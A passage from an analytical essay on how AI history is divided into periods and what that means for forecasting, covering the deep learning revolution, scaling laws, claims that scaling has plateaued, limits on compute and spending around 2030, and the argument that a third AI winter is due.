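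Galanos relies mainly on existing histories, but the ImageNet team's own 2009 abstract makes clear that ImageNet was built on WordNet. However, WordNet shaped the collection of images far more than it shaped the contest. At first the organizers also scored programs by how far apart the wrong and right answers were in WordNet's hierarchy, but they dropped that measure because it ranked the entries in the same order as the other one.

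A more accurate version of the second claim is that an old method began to work well once there was enough data and computing power. Growth in the computing power used for AI also sped up around 2010. Forecasters can track data and computing power in advance, so this kind of change is easier to anticipate than a sudden invention. But nobody in 2005 knew how much of either a neural network would need to outperform other methods, so tracking them would not have shown when that would happen.

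### What lost in 2012

AlexNet's main rivals were other machine learning systems, though popular accounts often present it as a victory over symbolic AI, the tradition of writing explicit rules and logical statements for a computer to follow. For the leading entries in 2010 and 2011, and the runner-up in 2012, researchers designed ways of summarizing the texture and edges in an image, then trained a statistical classifier, often a support vector machine, on the summaries. AlexNet replaced these hand-designed summaries with learned ones.

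Hand-written rules had lost much of their influence in AI by the early 1990s. Haigh reports that by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced them in parsing, the analysis of sentence structure. Judea Pearl's 1988 book on Bayesian networks, which update probabilities as evidence arrives, helped persuade researchers who had relied on strict logic to use probability. A forecaster who thinks AI relied on rules until 2012 overlooks about twenty years of statistical research.

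Cardon and colleagues also put the change earlier than 2012. They used citation data to compare the influence of publications on neural networks and on symbolic AI, and found that neural networks took the lead in the mid-1990s. Yet the same article describes 1995 to 2007 as a "colossal winter" for neural networks, when support was scarce and conferences rejected papers on them. Hindsight may explain the contradiction. Their collection runs to 2018, so it includes many papers written after AlexNet that cite research from the 1990s that few people valued at the time.

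During those lean years, the two sides also disagreed about what counted as good research. Researchers who favored support vector machines valued convexity. A convex problem is like a bowl with a single lowest point, so a program that keeps moving downhill will find the best solution. Training a neural network is more like moving through a landscape with many valleys, where the program may settle in a poor one. In 2007 LeCun gave a talk titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" and argued that good results mattered more than guarantees. Cardon and colleagues treat this as a change in the standard for judging methods, which helps explain why the ImageNet result persuaded so many people so quickly.

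### The perceptron controversy

Neural networks had themselves once seemed refuted. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify simple images by adjusting one layer of connections. In their 1969 book, Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine could not learn certain simple patterns, such as whether exactly one of two inputs was switched on. Many researchers concluded that neural networks in general were a dead end.

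In the thesis *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, based partly on interviews with participants, Olazaran (1991) found that the crisis came before the book. By the mid-1960s researchers knew that extra layers would overcome some of the perceptron's limits, but they had no good way to train them. Two of the three main American groups had abandoned neural networks by the time the book appeared. This weakens Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's claim that the book caused the first winter.

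The proofs applied only to networks with one adjustable layer. Minsky and Papert offered a pessimistic "intuitive judgement" about networks with more layers. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block pointed this out in a 1970 review, but he had little influence. DARPA had already chosen symbolic AI, and Rosenblatt had lost most of his grants by the time he died in 1971. According to figures that Cardon and colleagues cite, a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI funding from DARPA and the Air Force between 1964 and 1974.

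The dispute reopened in the 1980s, when backpropagation made it practical to train several layers. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that the official version of the dispute then changed. Minsky's and Papert's own remarks show the change. In 1981 Minsky said the book had put a stop to papers on perceptrons. In 1988, when neural networks were popular again, Papert said the AI field had "appropriated" their results as a proof that such networks were always bad.

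Olazaran goes further and argues that one side's technical superiority results from winning a scientific controversy, so it cannot explain the win. That describes 1969 fairly well, because nobody could yet test the disputed networks. But it describes 2012 badly, because AlexNet's rivals had accepted the same images and scoring and lost by almost ten points. A forecaster who hears that an approach to AI is finished should therefore ask whether anyone has tested it properly. A method without money or computers will produce few results, and people can easily mistake that for evidence against it.

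### Who made the label

Some of the people who did most to establish the deep learning revolution as a period had helped bring it about. In a 2015 review in Nature, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 contest. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes this line as an example of how people tell the story, and adds that nobody entered a deep learning model in the contest in 2010 or 2011. Terrence Sejnowski, who had developed an early multilayer network with Hinton in the 1980s, published the book *The Deep Learning Revolution* in 2018. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton shared that year's Turing Award.

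Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a rival group in Lugano, Switzerland, objected in 2015 that the Nature review neglected earlier researchers. One was Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained networks with several layers in Soviet Ukraine in the 1960s. Schmidhuber's own group had won a contest to recognize traffic signs with a convolutional network in 2011, a year before AlexNet. The history of backpropagation is also disputed. Cardon and colleagues list versions by Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970, Paul Werbos in 1974 and LeCun in 1985, all before the famous 1986 paper.

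The dispute is mainly about credit, but it also affects forecasts. Suppose someone uses deep learning to estimate how long a new idea in AI takes to pay off. The time to AlexNet is 42 years if the idea dates from Linnainmaa's work in 1970, 26 years if it dates from 1986, and six years if it dates from 2006, when Hinton began to promote the name "deep learning".

### From AI to machine learning and back

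Neural networks disappeared from AI textbooks during the 1970s and 1980s, but research on them continued in psychology and engineering departments, often under the names "pattern recognition" and "machine learning". In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh compares AI to a commercial brand that can drop its original products and take on new ones. He says the brand narrowed to symbolic work between the 1970s and the 1990s and has moved away from it in the past decade.

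Both sides kept up the separation. Galanos quotes a 1988 DARPA study whose leader described AI as an advance that had already matured and neural networks as the next one. Neither the 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet nor the 2012 paper that introduced AlexNet used the term "AI". In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing Europe's main AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested. They already had a large conference of their own, which grew much bigger than AAAI's.

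Once deep learning had succeeded, companies, journalists and many researchers began calling it AI, and histories of AI changed to match. Galanos notes that Metz's 2021 book on deep learning starts the story of AI in 1958 with Rosenblatt and hardly mentions Minsky or McCarthy. McCarthy had chosen the term "artificial intelligence" partly to distance himself from cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and animals. Neural networks came from cybernetics, and the term now refers mainly to them.

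Renaming can't lower an error rate, so it doesn't explain the ImageNet results, but it can distort counts of papers, companies or investment. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 papers a year under the name "AI" and 2,000 under "machine learning". Over five years the first number stays flat and the second grows by 10% a year, to 3,221. If half the machine learning authors then start calling their work AI, the number of AI papers rises to about 2,610, an increase of 161%, although the combined total has grown by only 41%. A forecaster who extrapolates the count of "AI" papers through such a change will mistake relabelled papers for new research.

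### Two opposite forecasts from one label

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, drew two forecasts from the deep learning revolution in *The Four Waves of A.I.*, an essay adapted from his book *AI Superpowers*. Lee (2018) wrote that AI had moved "from the era of discovery to the era of implementation", in which companies and governments would find uses for what researchers had already invented. But he wrote that nobody knew enough even to estimate a date for human-level AI, which would take dozens of big breakthroughs, and that the field had seen one in 60 years.

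These forecasts are compatible if the first covers the near future and the second covers the distant future. Both assume that progress comes in rare, separate breakthroughs and that deep learning is the only one so far.

One breakthrough in 60 years is very little evidence for a rate. At that rate, two dozen would take 1,440 years, a figure Lee never proposed. If breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from one every 11 years to one every 2,400 years. Lee was therefore right that the record could not supply a date, but it also gave him no reason to think the next breakthrough was far away.

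The count of one breakthrough was doubtful too. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. In October 2018, according to Quartz's *There's only been one AI breakthrough*, Lee still described AI's recent successes as "mere applications" of deep learning and told an audience not to expect an age of many discoveries. If the transformer was a second breakthrough, it had already happened when Lee spoke, but its importance became obvious only later.

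Lee's other forecast is easier to check. The usual phrase, "age of implementation", appears in Fortune's 2018 review of the book and in its report of a conference that November. Lee said at the conference that countries were now racing to implement AI faster and better, rather than to invent it. He expected this to favour China, which had more data and many capable entrepreneurs. In a 2020 interview with Project Syndicate, he still described a move from discovery to implementation. That year OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many kinds of task from a few written examples.

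Lee was right that existing methods would spread through business, a claim he qualified in his essay with the words "for now, at least". But invention in research laboratories still mattered a great deal. Lee had described AI as limited to single, clearly defined domains, with no known engineering path to reasoning, planning or common sense. A single language model can now write software, translate and work through mathematics problems. OpenAI, an American company whose founders included Sutskever of the AlexNet team, set off the next boom when it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

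A defender of Lee could reply that language models are also neural networks, and therefore applications of the one breakthrough. On that definition the forecast still holds, but it is almost useless to an investor or a government because it allows any amount of progress as long as the systems are neural networks. Someone could have made the same argument about ImageNet in 2012. AlexNet cut the best error rate by a factor of 1.6, and the networks of the next three years cut it by a further factor of 4.6, mostly through new designs. Anyone who expected only applications after 2012 would have failed to predict most of the improvement.

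## The scaling era and claims that it has ended

The scaling era is named for the practice of giving transformers more parameters and training them on more text with more computing power. The model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers call this stage pretraining because further training usually follows it.

If larger pretraining runs define the scaling era, it lasts as long as they are the main source of better models. Some writers use "scaling" more loosely, for any growth in the computing power that goes into AI. Much of the disagreement about whether the era is over comes from this double meaning, because pretraining could lose its leading role while total computing power kept growing.

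### How a scaling law works

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters, data and computation. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) credits that work with letting developers use results at one scale to form expectations about another. For computation, the standard formula, as in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), is:

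L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the amount of computation in the training run, C₀ is a constant, and α determines how quickly the loss falls. Suppose α is 0.05, close to the 2020 estimate, and a model starts with a loss of 3.0. This loss is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens.

| Computation | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3.00 | 20 |
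| 10 units | 2.67 | 14 |
| 100 units | 2.38 | 11 |
| 1,000 units | 2.12 | 8 |

Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 11%. Starting from one unit of computation, the first increase adds 9 units, and the second adds 90 for a slightly smaller gain. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much computation.

Scaling laws have therefore implied diminishing returns from the start. If an extra $1 billion buys a developer less improvement than it did three years ago, that confirms the law. The law would break down only if the loss stopped following the curve. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that progress along the curve depends on repeatedly getting more useful computation out of the same resources.

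Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. With the exponent above, that growth lowers the loss by about 8% a year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warns that it is an observed regularity and may fail at larger scales. Researchers also can't tell from a lower loss what a model will be able to do. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak hypothesis, that error falls as a power of computation, from a strong one, that new abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that evidence could refute the weak hypothesis but not the strong one, because the strong one doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. A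 forecaster who expects scaling to produce human-level AI has to assume something like the strong hypothesis.

GPT-3 made scaling famous, though not at once. It had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that when the paper appeared in May 2020, most commentators thought OpenAI had wasted a huge amount of computation on moderately better test scores. One response was titled "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". But Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* says that by the time of GPT-3 it was clear that scaling was working, because the text was so much better than GPT-2's.

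Gwern was an early advocate of scaling and may exaggerate how much others scoffed at it. But the two accounts suggest that people saw 2020 as the start of an era only in retrospect. Someone who surveyed opinion that June might have concluded that scaling was already reaching its limits.

### "The Bitter Lesson" as a forecast

The best-known argument for scaling is Richard Sutton's short essay "The Bitter Lesson", published in March 2019, before GPT-3. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, describes a pattern that repeats across seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and a general method that can use more computing power overtakes the program.

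Sutton's historical examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs that relied on human ideas about the game. He also forecast that general methods based on search and learning would keep winning, because computation keeps getting cheaper.

Sutton's history is selective because he chose cases in which the general method had already won. Neural networks are a general method, yet they lost ground to support vector machines for more than a decade before 2012. Sutton's lesson turned out to be right about them, but an investor in 1995 could not have used it to predict a 17-year wait. AlexNet's 2012 victory also depended on categories and labels that people supplied by hand.

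It is also unclear whether the lesson favours language models. They use enormous amounts of computation, as Sutton recommended, but they learn mostly from what humans have written. David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, left to found a company that aims to use no human data. Transformer reports that he raised more than $1 billion for it in April 2026. People who accept "The Bitter Lesson" can therefore disagree about whether the current approach will last.

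### Rival names and dates

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Gavin Leech, a researcher, date the scaling era in the subtitle of their book of interviews, *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025*. Ilya Sutskever of the AlexNet team has dated it in two different ways. In late 2024 he told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that the field was now back in an age of wonder and discovery, as quoted in *Is AI progress slowing down?*

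A year later he gave different dates in an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He called 2012 to 2020 an "age of research" and 2020 to 2025, "plus or minus", the age of scaling. He described scaling as a low-risk investment because a company that added computation and data could be sure of getting something back, whereas research offered no such assurance. He thought every company had ended up doing the same thing, and that further progress would again depend on ideas.

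In April 2025 Silver and Sutton's essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposed dividing AI history by the source of systems' training data. It described an era of simulation, in which programs mastered games by playing them, followed by an era of human data, in which language models learned from text. Silver and Sutton expected an era of experience to come next, with systems learning mainly from the results of their own actions. This scheme has no separate scaling era, since developers could scale up systems in any of the three.

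The computer scientist Sara Hooker questions whether scale deserved so much credit. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she places the dispute within a decades-old debate in computer science about whether bigger is always better. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the link between training computation and performance is uncertain and changing fast.

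| Proposed by | Periods | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Leech | Scaling, 2019–2025 | The rise of large language models |
| Sutskever, late 2024 | Scaling in the 2010s, then discovery | Whether researchers are looking for something new |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | Research 2012–2020, scaling 2020–2025, then research again | Whether companies follow one known recipe |
| Silver and Sutton | Simulation, human data, then experience | Where training data comes from |
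| Hooker | A slow decline of scaling, with no fixed end | How much extra computation improves a model |

The start dates differ by up to a decade. The end dates vary less, mainly because each author ended the era at about the time of writing. In 2024 Sutskever thought the era was over, but a year later he extended it to 2025. Some of these authors also have a financial interest in whether the era has ended. Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, so it has a better chance if ideas matter more than computing power. Companies that have spent heavily on data centres have the opposite interest.

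Hooker's main evidence is that small models now outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Both comparisons are between a newer small model and an older large one, and they count parameters rather than computation. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much computation in training.

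A fivefold saving with better performance is still a large gain in efficiency. But developers can use most of the same techniques in larger models, so the gain doesn't show that size has stopped helping.

### The argument for a plateau

The plateau argument has three premises: progress since 2020 depended on larger pretraining runs, the returns from those runs are falling, and nothing else drives progress as fast. If all three are true, progress will slow.

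Larger training runs clearly account for much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but for less of the progress that followed. Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* lists techniques that improved models considerably while adding little training computation, such as training them to follow instructions, teaching small models from the outputs of large ones, and having models write out their reasoning. This list suggests that progress may not slow, although people often cite the essay as evidence that it will. The more that progress came from other techniques, the less it should suffer when pretraining gains shrink.

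The claim that returns are falling has several versions. Returns per unit of computation have always fallen, as the scaling law implies. A more serious worry is that developers will run out of training data. Sutskever told Patel that pretraining data is "very clearly finite", since there is only so much human writing. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, had raised similar doubts in 2022. He cited a draft paper, to which he was contributing, that estimated that mastering one benchmark by scaling would take more than a quarter of US electricity consumption.

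That estimate assumed that developers would keep using the same method with the same efficiency. Such forecasts are useful for ruling out a method but are a poor guide to when AI systems will solve a benchmark, because developers look for a more efficient method when the current one would require so many resources.

The claim that nothing else drives progress as fast was most plausible before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer could check, and let it spend more computation on each question. OpenAI published a chart showing that o1's score on a mathematics competition rose smoothly with the computation used for this training and for answering. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, had earlier found that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved its play as much as making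 it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

Poker is a narrow game, and o1's gains also had diminishing returns, since each equal improvement required several times more computation. A company pays for pretraining once, but it pays for longer answers every time someone asks a question. These costs were a reason to doubt that reasoning models could sustain the pace for decades, but much less reason to expect a slowdown in 2025, when developers had only just started using the method.

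### The wall that people saw in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 The Information and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting disappointing gains from their newest pretraining runs. The most detailed story was about an OpenAI model known internally as Orion. According to *Has AI scaling hit a limit?*, by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, Orion matched GPT-4 after only 20% of its training, but the rest of the training improved it much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Orion was also not consistently better than earlier models at writing code.

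Many commentators concluded that scaling had hit a wall. They could have meant that the loss no longer followed the scaling curve, that it did but users noticed little difference, or that developers lacked the text or money to continue. A shortage of text might ease if developers found other training data, while a break in the curve would suggest a problem with the method itself.

In the best-documented case, OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and later discontinued it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the model's technical improvements as consistent with scaling laws, but cites its withdrawal as a sign that further scaling may not always bring a proportionate economic return.

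Not everyone at the time accepted that scaling had ended. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, wrote that December that the lack of a convincing leap since GPT-4 had persuaded many people that model scaling was dead and that the future lay in computation at the time of answering. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl that Willison was recommending, called it premature to declare model scaling dead. It noted that industry insiders had changed their story abruptly, which is a reason not to trust the new story automatically any more than the old one.

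The same argument returned when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users were underwhelmed, and some were also annoyed that OpenAI had withdrawn an older model they liked, which it soon restored. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach (2026) reports Marcus's view that anyone could see the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-4 without a benchmark, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was marginal and took careful measurement to detect.

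Version numbers are a poor basis for that comparison. OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including the reasoning models o1 and o3, so many users were comparing GPT-5 with a model only a few months old. Companies also choose which model gets the next whole number, so a version number, like a period label, can make one step look like a break in the trend and make another easy to miss.

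Released products also lagged behind what laboratories could do. In July 2025, a few weeks before GPT-5 appeared, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary school students. A forecaster who judged the field by GPT-5's reception would have missed this more important result.

### What followed

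By July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* stated that AI systems had already made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three papers soon afterwards.

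OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. The typical result took about as much computation as three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computation at $100 to $1,000, which leaves out the cost of building the model. That is cheap for a research result, and it weakens the objection that reasoning models would be too expensive to matter. The most famous result in the collection, about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computation.

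On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic settled the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's internal models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that nothing like it had happened before in the history of science. A few years earlier, people had mocked such models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. Leech and colleagues report that the October papers alone contain solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems.

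Counts like these exaggerate how fast the ability grew. If many problems are similarly hard, a modest improvement can bring many of them within reach at once, and OpenAI added to the total by trying thousands of problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, was not aware of any direct practical use for the October results, although he thought that anyone who dwelt on this misunderstood how mathematics contributes to science. But a jump this large is very hard to reconcile with a plateau that began in 2024 or 2025.

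Mathematics also suits reasoning models unusually well, because a computer can mark so much of the practice material. A defender of the plateau argument could say that progress has slowed on everything else. Sutskever made a similar complaint in 2025. Models did very well on difficult tests, but when he asked one to fix a bug, it might introduce a second, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

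Epoch AI's broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the trend among reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index therefore shows no sign of a slowdown, and some analysts see an acceleration since 2024. But benchmarks still favour tasks that are easy to mark. The plateau argument could be right about work that is hard to check, though its supporters made a much broader forecast.

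The mistake was to treat a change in training methods as the end of progress. Suppose that larger pretraining runs add 6 points a year to a test score and everything else adds 2. If pretraining's contribution halves to 3 while reinforcement learning and other methods come to add 7, the yearly gain rises from 8 points to 10. Historians could fairly say that the scaling era had ended, but a forecast of slower progress based on that would be wrong.

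Shortly after his interview, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep improving models and that progress would not stall, but that something important would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has similarly estimated a chance of about 50% that human-level AI needs one or two more big ideas. Both statements are about how far the current approach can eventually go, and neither implies that progress will be slow in the next few years.

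Even the change of recipe was only partial. Sutskever said that companies were reportedly using more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but also that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining. He wasn't sure whether to call the new use of computation scaling. A company that multiplies its reinforcement learning budget by ten is still increasing computation, but for a different kind of training. Whether the scaling era has ended depends on whether the label refers to increasing computation in general or to scaling up pretraining in particular.

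### Limits on chips, power, data and money

A better case for a slowdown rests on limits to spending rather than on any claim about eras. Developers have increased training computation partly through better chips and partly by spending much more, and spending can't grow faster than the economy forever. If spending levels off around 2030, progress will lose one of its main sources. On this view, human-level AI will either arrive by about then or take much longer.

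According to the forum essay *Slowdown After 2028*, the computing power of the largest training systems has been growing 3.55-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grows only 1.4-fold. To keep up that pace, a developer would need a $140 billion system in 2028 and a $770 billion system in 2030. The essay describes the 2028 system as borderline plausible and the 2030 one as unlikely unless AI has become much more capable by then.

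Once spending stops rising, growth falls to 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and growing that much again would take another 22 years.

A forecaster might give each tenfold increase in computation a 10% chance of producing human-level AI. That chance is about 5.5% a year if computation grows 3.55-fold annually, and falls to about 1.5% a year if growth slows to 1.4-fold. If human-level AI has not arrived by then, the forecaster should expect a long wait.

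Current spending shows why the pace can't last. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If that spending kept growing fourfold each year, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year by late 2029, roughly 8% of US economic output. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also projected that the combined capital spending of five of the largest technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they must borrow, raise money or slow down.

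Power is a similar constraint. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. One recent record holder, in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. Four more years at that pace would multiply computing capacity by 116. If chips delivered 1.4 times as much computing per watt and per dollar each year, the resulting site would cost about $1 trillion and need about 33 gigawatts. All the world's AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts.

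Data is harder to assess. The supply of human writing grows slowly, but reinforcement learning produces new training material whenever a model attempts a problem. Developers still have to provide the problems and a way to grade the answers, which is much easier for mathematics and code than for management or original research.

Growth in the supply of chips has already slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The doubling time rose from under five months to about nine. Epoch also found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

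The fall from sixfold to 2.5-fold is weak evidence that limits are beginning to slow growth, because 2023 was an exceptional year in which companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Other measures of supply have grown faster than new chip capacity. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total installed capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

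The slower growth in chip sales still limits training runs, which can outgrow the supply of chips only for a while. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while installed capacity grows 3.3-fold, the run's share of the total rises by half each year. Starting from 1% of the world's capacity, the largest run would need all of it after about 11 years, and after fewer than seven if capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year.

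The main reason to doubt that a hardware slowdown would be so severe for AI is that methods are also becoming more efficient. If better methods triple the value of each unit of computation every year, effective computation grows about 10.7-fold a year now and would grow 4.2-fold a year after spending levels off. Measured by the number of tenfold increases per year, progress would slow by about 40%, compared with 73% for hardware alone. The arrival of human-level AI in the 2030s would then not be very surprising.

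Whether efficiency would keep improving depends on how much computation researchers need to find better methods. Sutskever pointed out to Patel that the Toronto group trained AlexNet on two graphics processors and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became standard only after people tested it at larger and larger scales. A freeze in spending would do little harm to research if Sutskever is right, but if Patel is right, efficiency gains would slow along with hardware unless AI systems took over enough of the research to make up for it.

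Investment might also keep growing for longer than the argument assumes. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens from AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Customers short of computing power may pay enough to finance more of it, at least for a few years. A collapse in investment could instead bring the slowdown forward.

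The case for a slowdown around 2030 is therefore much stronger than the case for a plateau in 2024 or 2025, because it rests on measurable growth rates. But "by 2030 or much later" is too stark, since spending growth will probably taper rather than stop in a single year. A model already in use can also keep improving through better training and cheaper operation. New chip capacity grew far more slowly after 2023, yet the breakthroughs in mathematics still came in 2026.

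## The argument that a third AI winter is due

People who say that a third AI winter is due argue from history, whereas the case for a slowdown around 2030 uses growth rates in chips and spending. They reason that AI has had two winters, that both followed a period of overpromising, that the present boom is of the same kind, and that a third winter is therefore likely. By calling it "due", they also imply that it should come soon.

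Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022) divide the history of AI into three cycles in *A Brief History of AI*. They write that AI has "essentially fallen apart twice", each time after a period of popular success. Henry Kautz, an American computer scientist, used the same count in the title of a 2020 lecture to AAAI, "The Third AI Summer". Calling a period the third summer encourages people to expect a third winter, but the count is not evidence about what will happen.

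### Overpromising and other causes

The claim that there have been two AI winters is doubtful, since the downturn of the 1970s was severe mainly in Britain. The claim that overpromising caused both winters also has problems.

Toosi and colleagues blame the first winter on media hype and experts' exaggerated predictions. They say two official reports then turned governments against AI: Lighthill's in Britain and a 1966 report by an American committee called ALPAC. They wrongly state that the reports mainly targeted neural networks. ALPAC assessed machine translation and found it slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Lighthill most harshly criticized robots and general intelligent machines.

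The same review lists technical causes that have little to do with promises. Early programs solved toy problems by combining simple steps, and researchers assumed faster computers would solve larger ones. Work on computational complexity showed that many of those larger problems were intractable because the number of possibilities grew too quickly for any computer to search.

To show that overpromising causes winters, someone would also need to look at cases like the Semantic Web, where researchers promised too much and no winter followed.

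Hendler (2008), in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, explained the winter of the 1980s differently. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarizes the explanation as three conditions that came together. The US government cut its AI funding in the 1970s, and the effect took five to ten years to arrive because projects it had already approved continued to completion. AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and favoured topics where they had made less progress. Meanwhile, AI hardware became much cheaper and easier to own, which upset the balance of power within research.

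The funding condition doesn't fit the dates well. If the main cuts came in 1974, their delayed effect should have appeared between 1979 and 1984, when the expert systems boom was growing. US federal spending on AI was still rising in 1988. The hardware condition has better support, because cheap general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for Lisp machines.

Wilson thinks the conditions are too subjective to say firmly whether they hold today, but a rough comparison is still possible. Companies now pay for most of the development of leading models, so a cut in government grants would do less immediate damage than in the 1970s. Such a cut could still reduce the supply of trained researchers some years later. There is little sign of anyone disowning AI's successes. If anything, companies and researchers now apply the name "AI" to work they would once have called something else.

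Cheap hardware is the condition most likely to return. If customers could run good enough models on their own inexpensive machines, companies that had borrowed to build data centres would lose revenue, much as the makers of Lisp machines did. Investors might well call the result an AI winter, even though the cause would be AI becoming cheaper and easier to get.

### How far the present boom resembles the last one

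Senator finds real similarities between expert systems and language models. In the 1980s, companies such as Teknowledge and Intellicorp sold "shells", expert systems without any expert knowledge in them. Customers wanted finished products for their own line of business, because collecting and encoding the knowledge was the main cost. Selling the tools was not a viable business, and none of the four best-known companies exists today.

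A company that sells access to a general language model could have the same trouble if fitting the model to a customer's work costs more than the model is worth. Senator cites one estimate that 78% of organizations use AI for at least one function and another that 95% of companies' generative AI pilot projects fail. The history of medical expert systems is also a warning. They did little to raise doctors' productivity because diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job.

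Unlike a shell, a language model comes with a great deal of knowledge learned from text on the internet. As Senator notes, nobody has curated that knowledge and some of it is wrong, but a customer can start using it on the first day. Buyers of an empty shell had to interview their own specialists and write the rules before it did anything useful.

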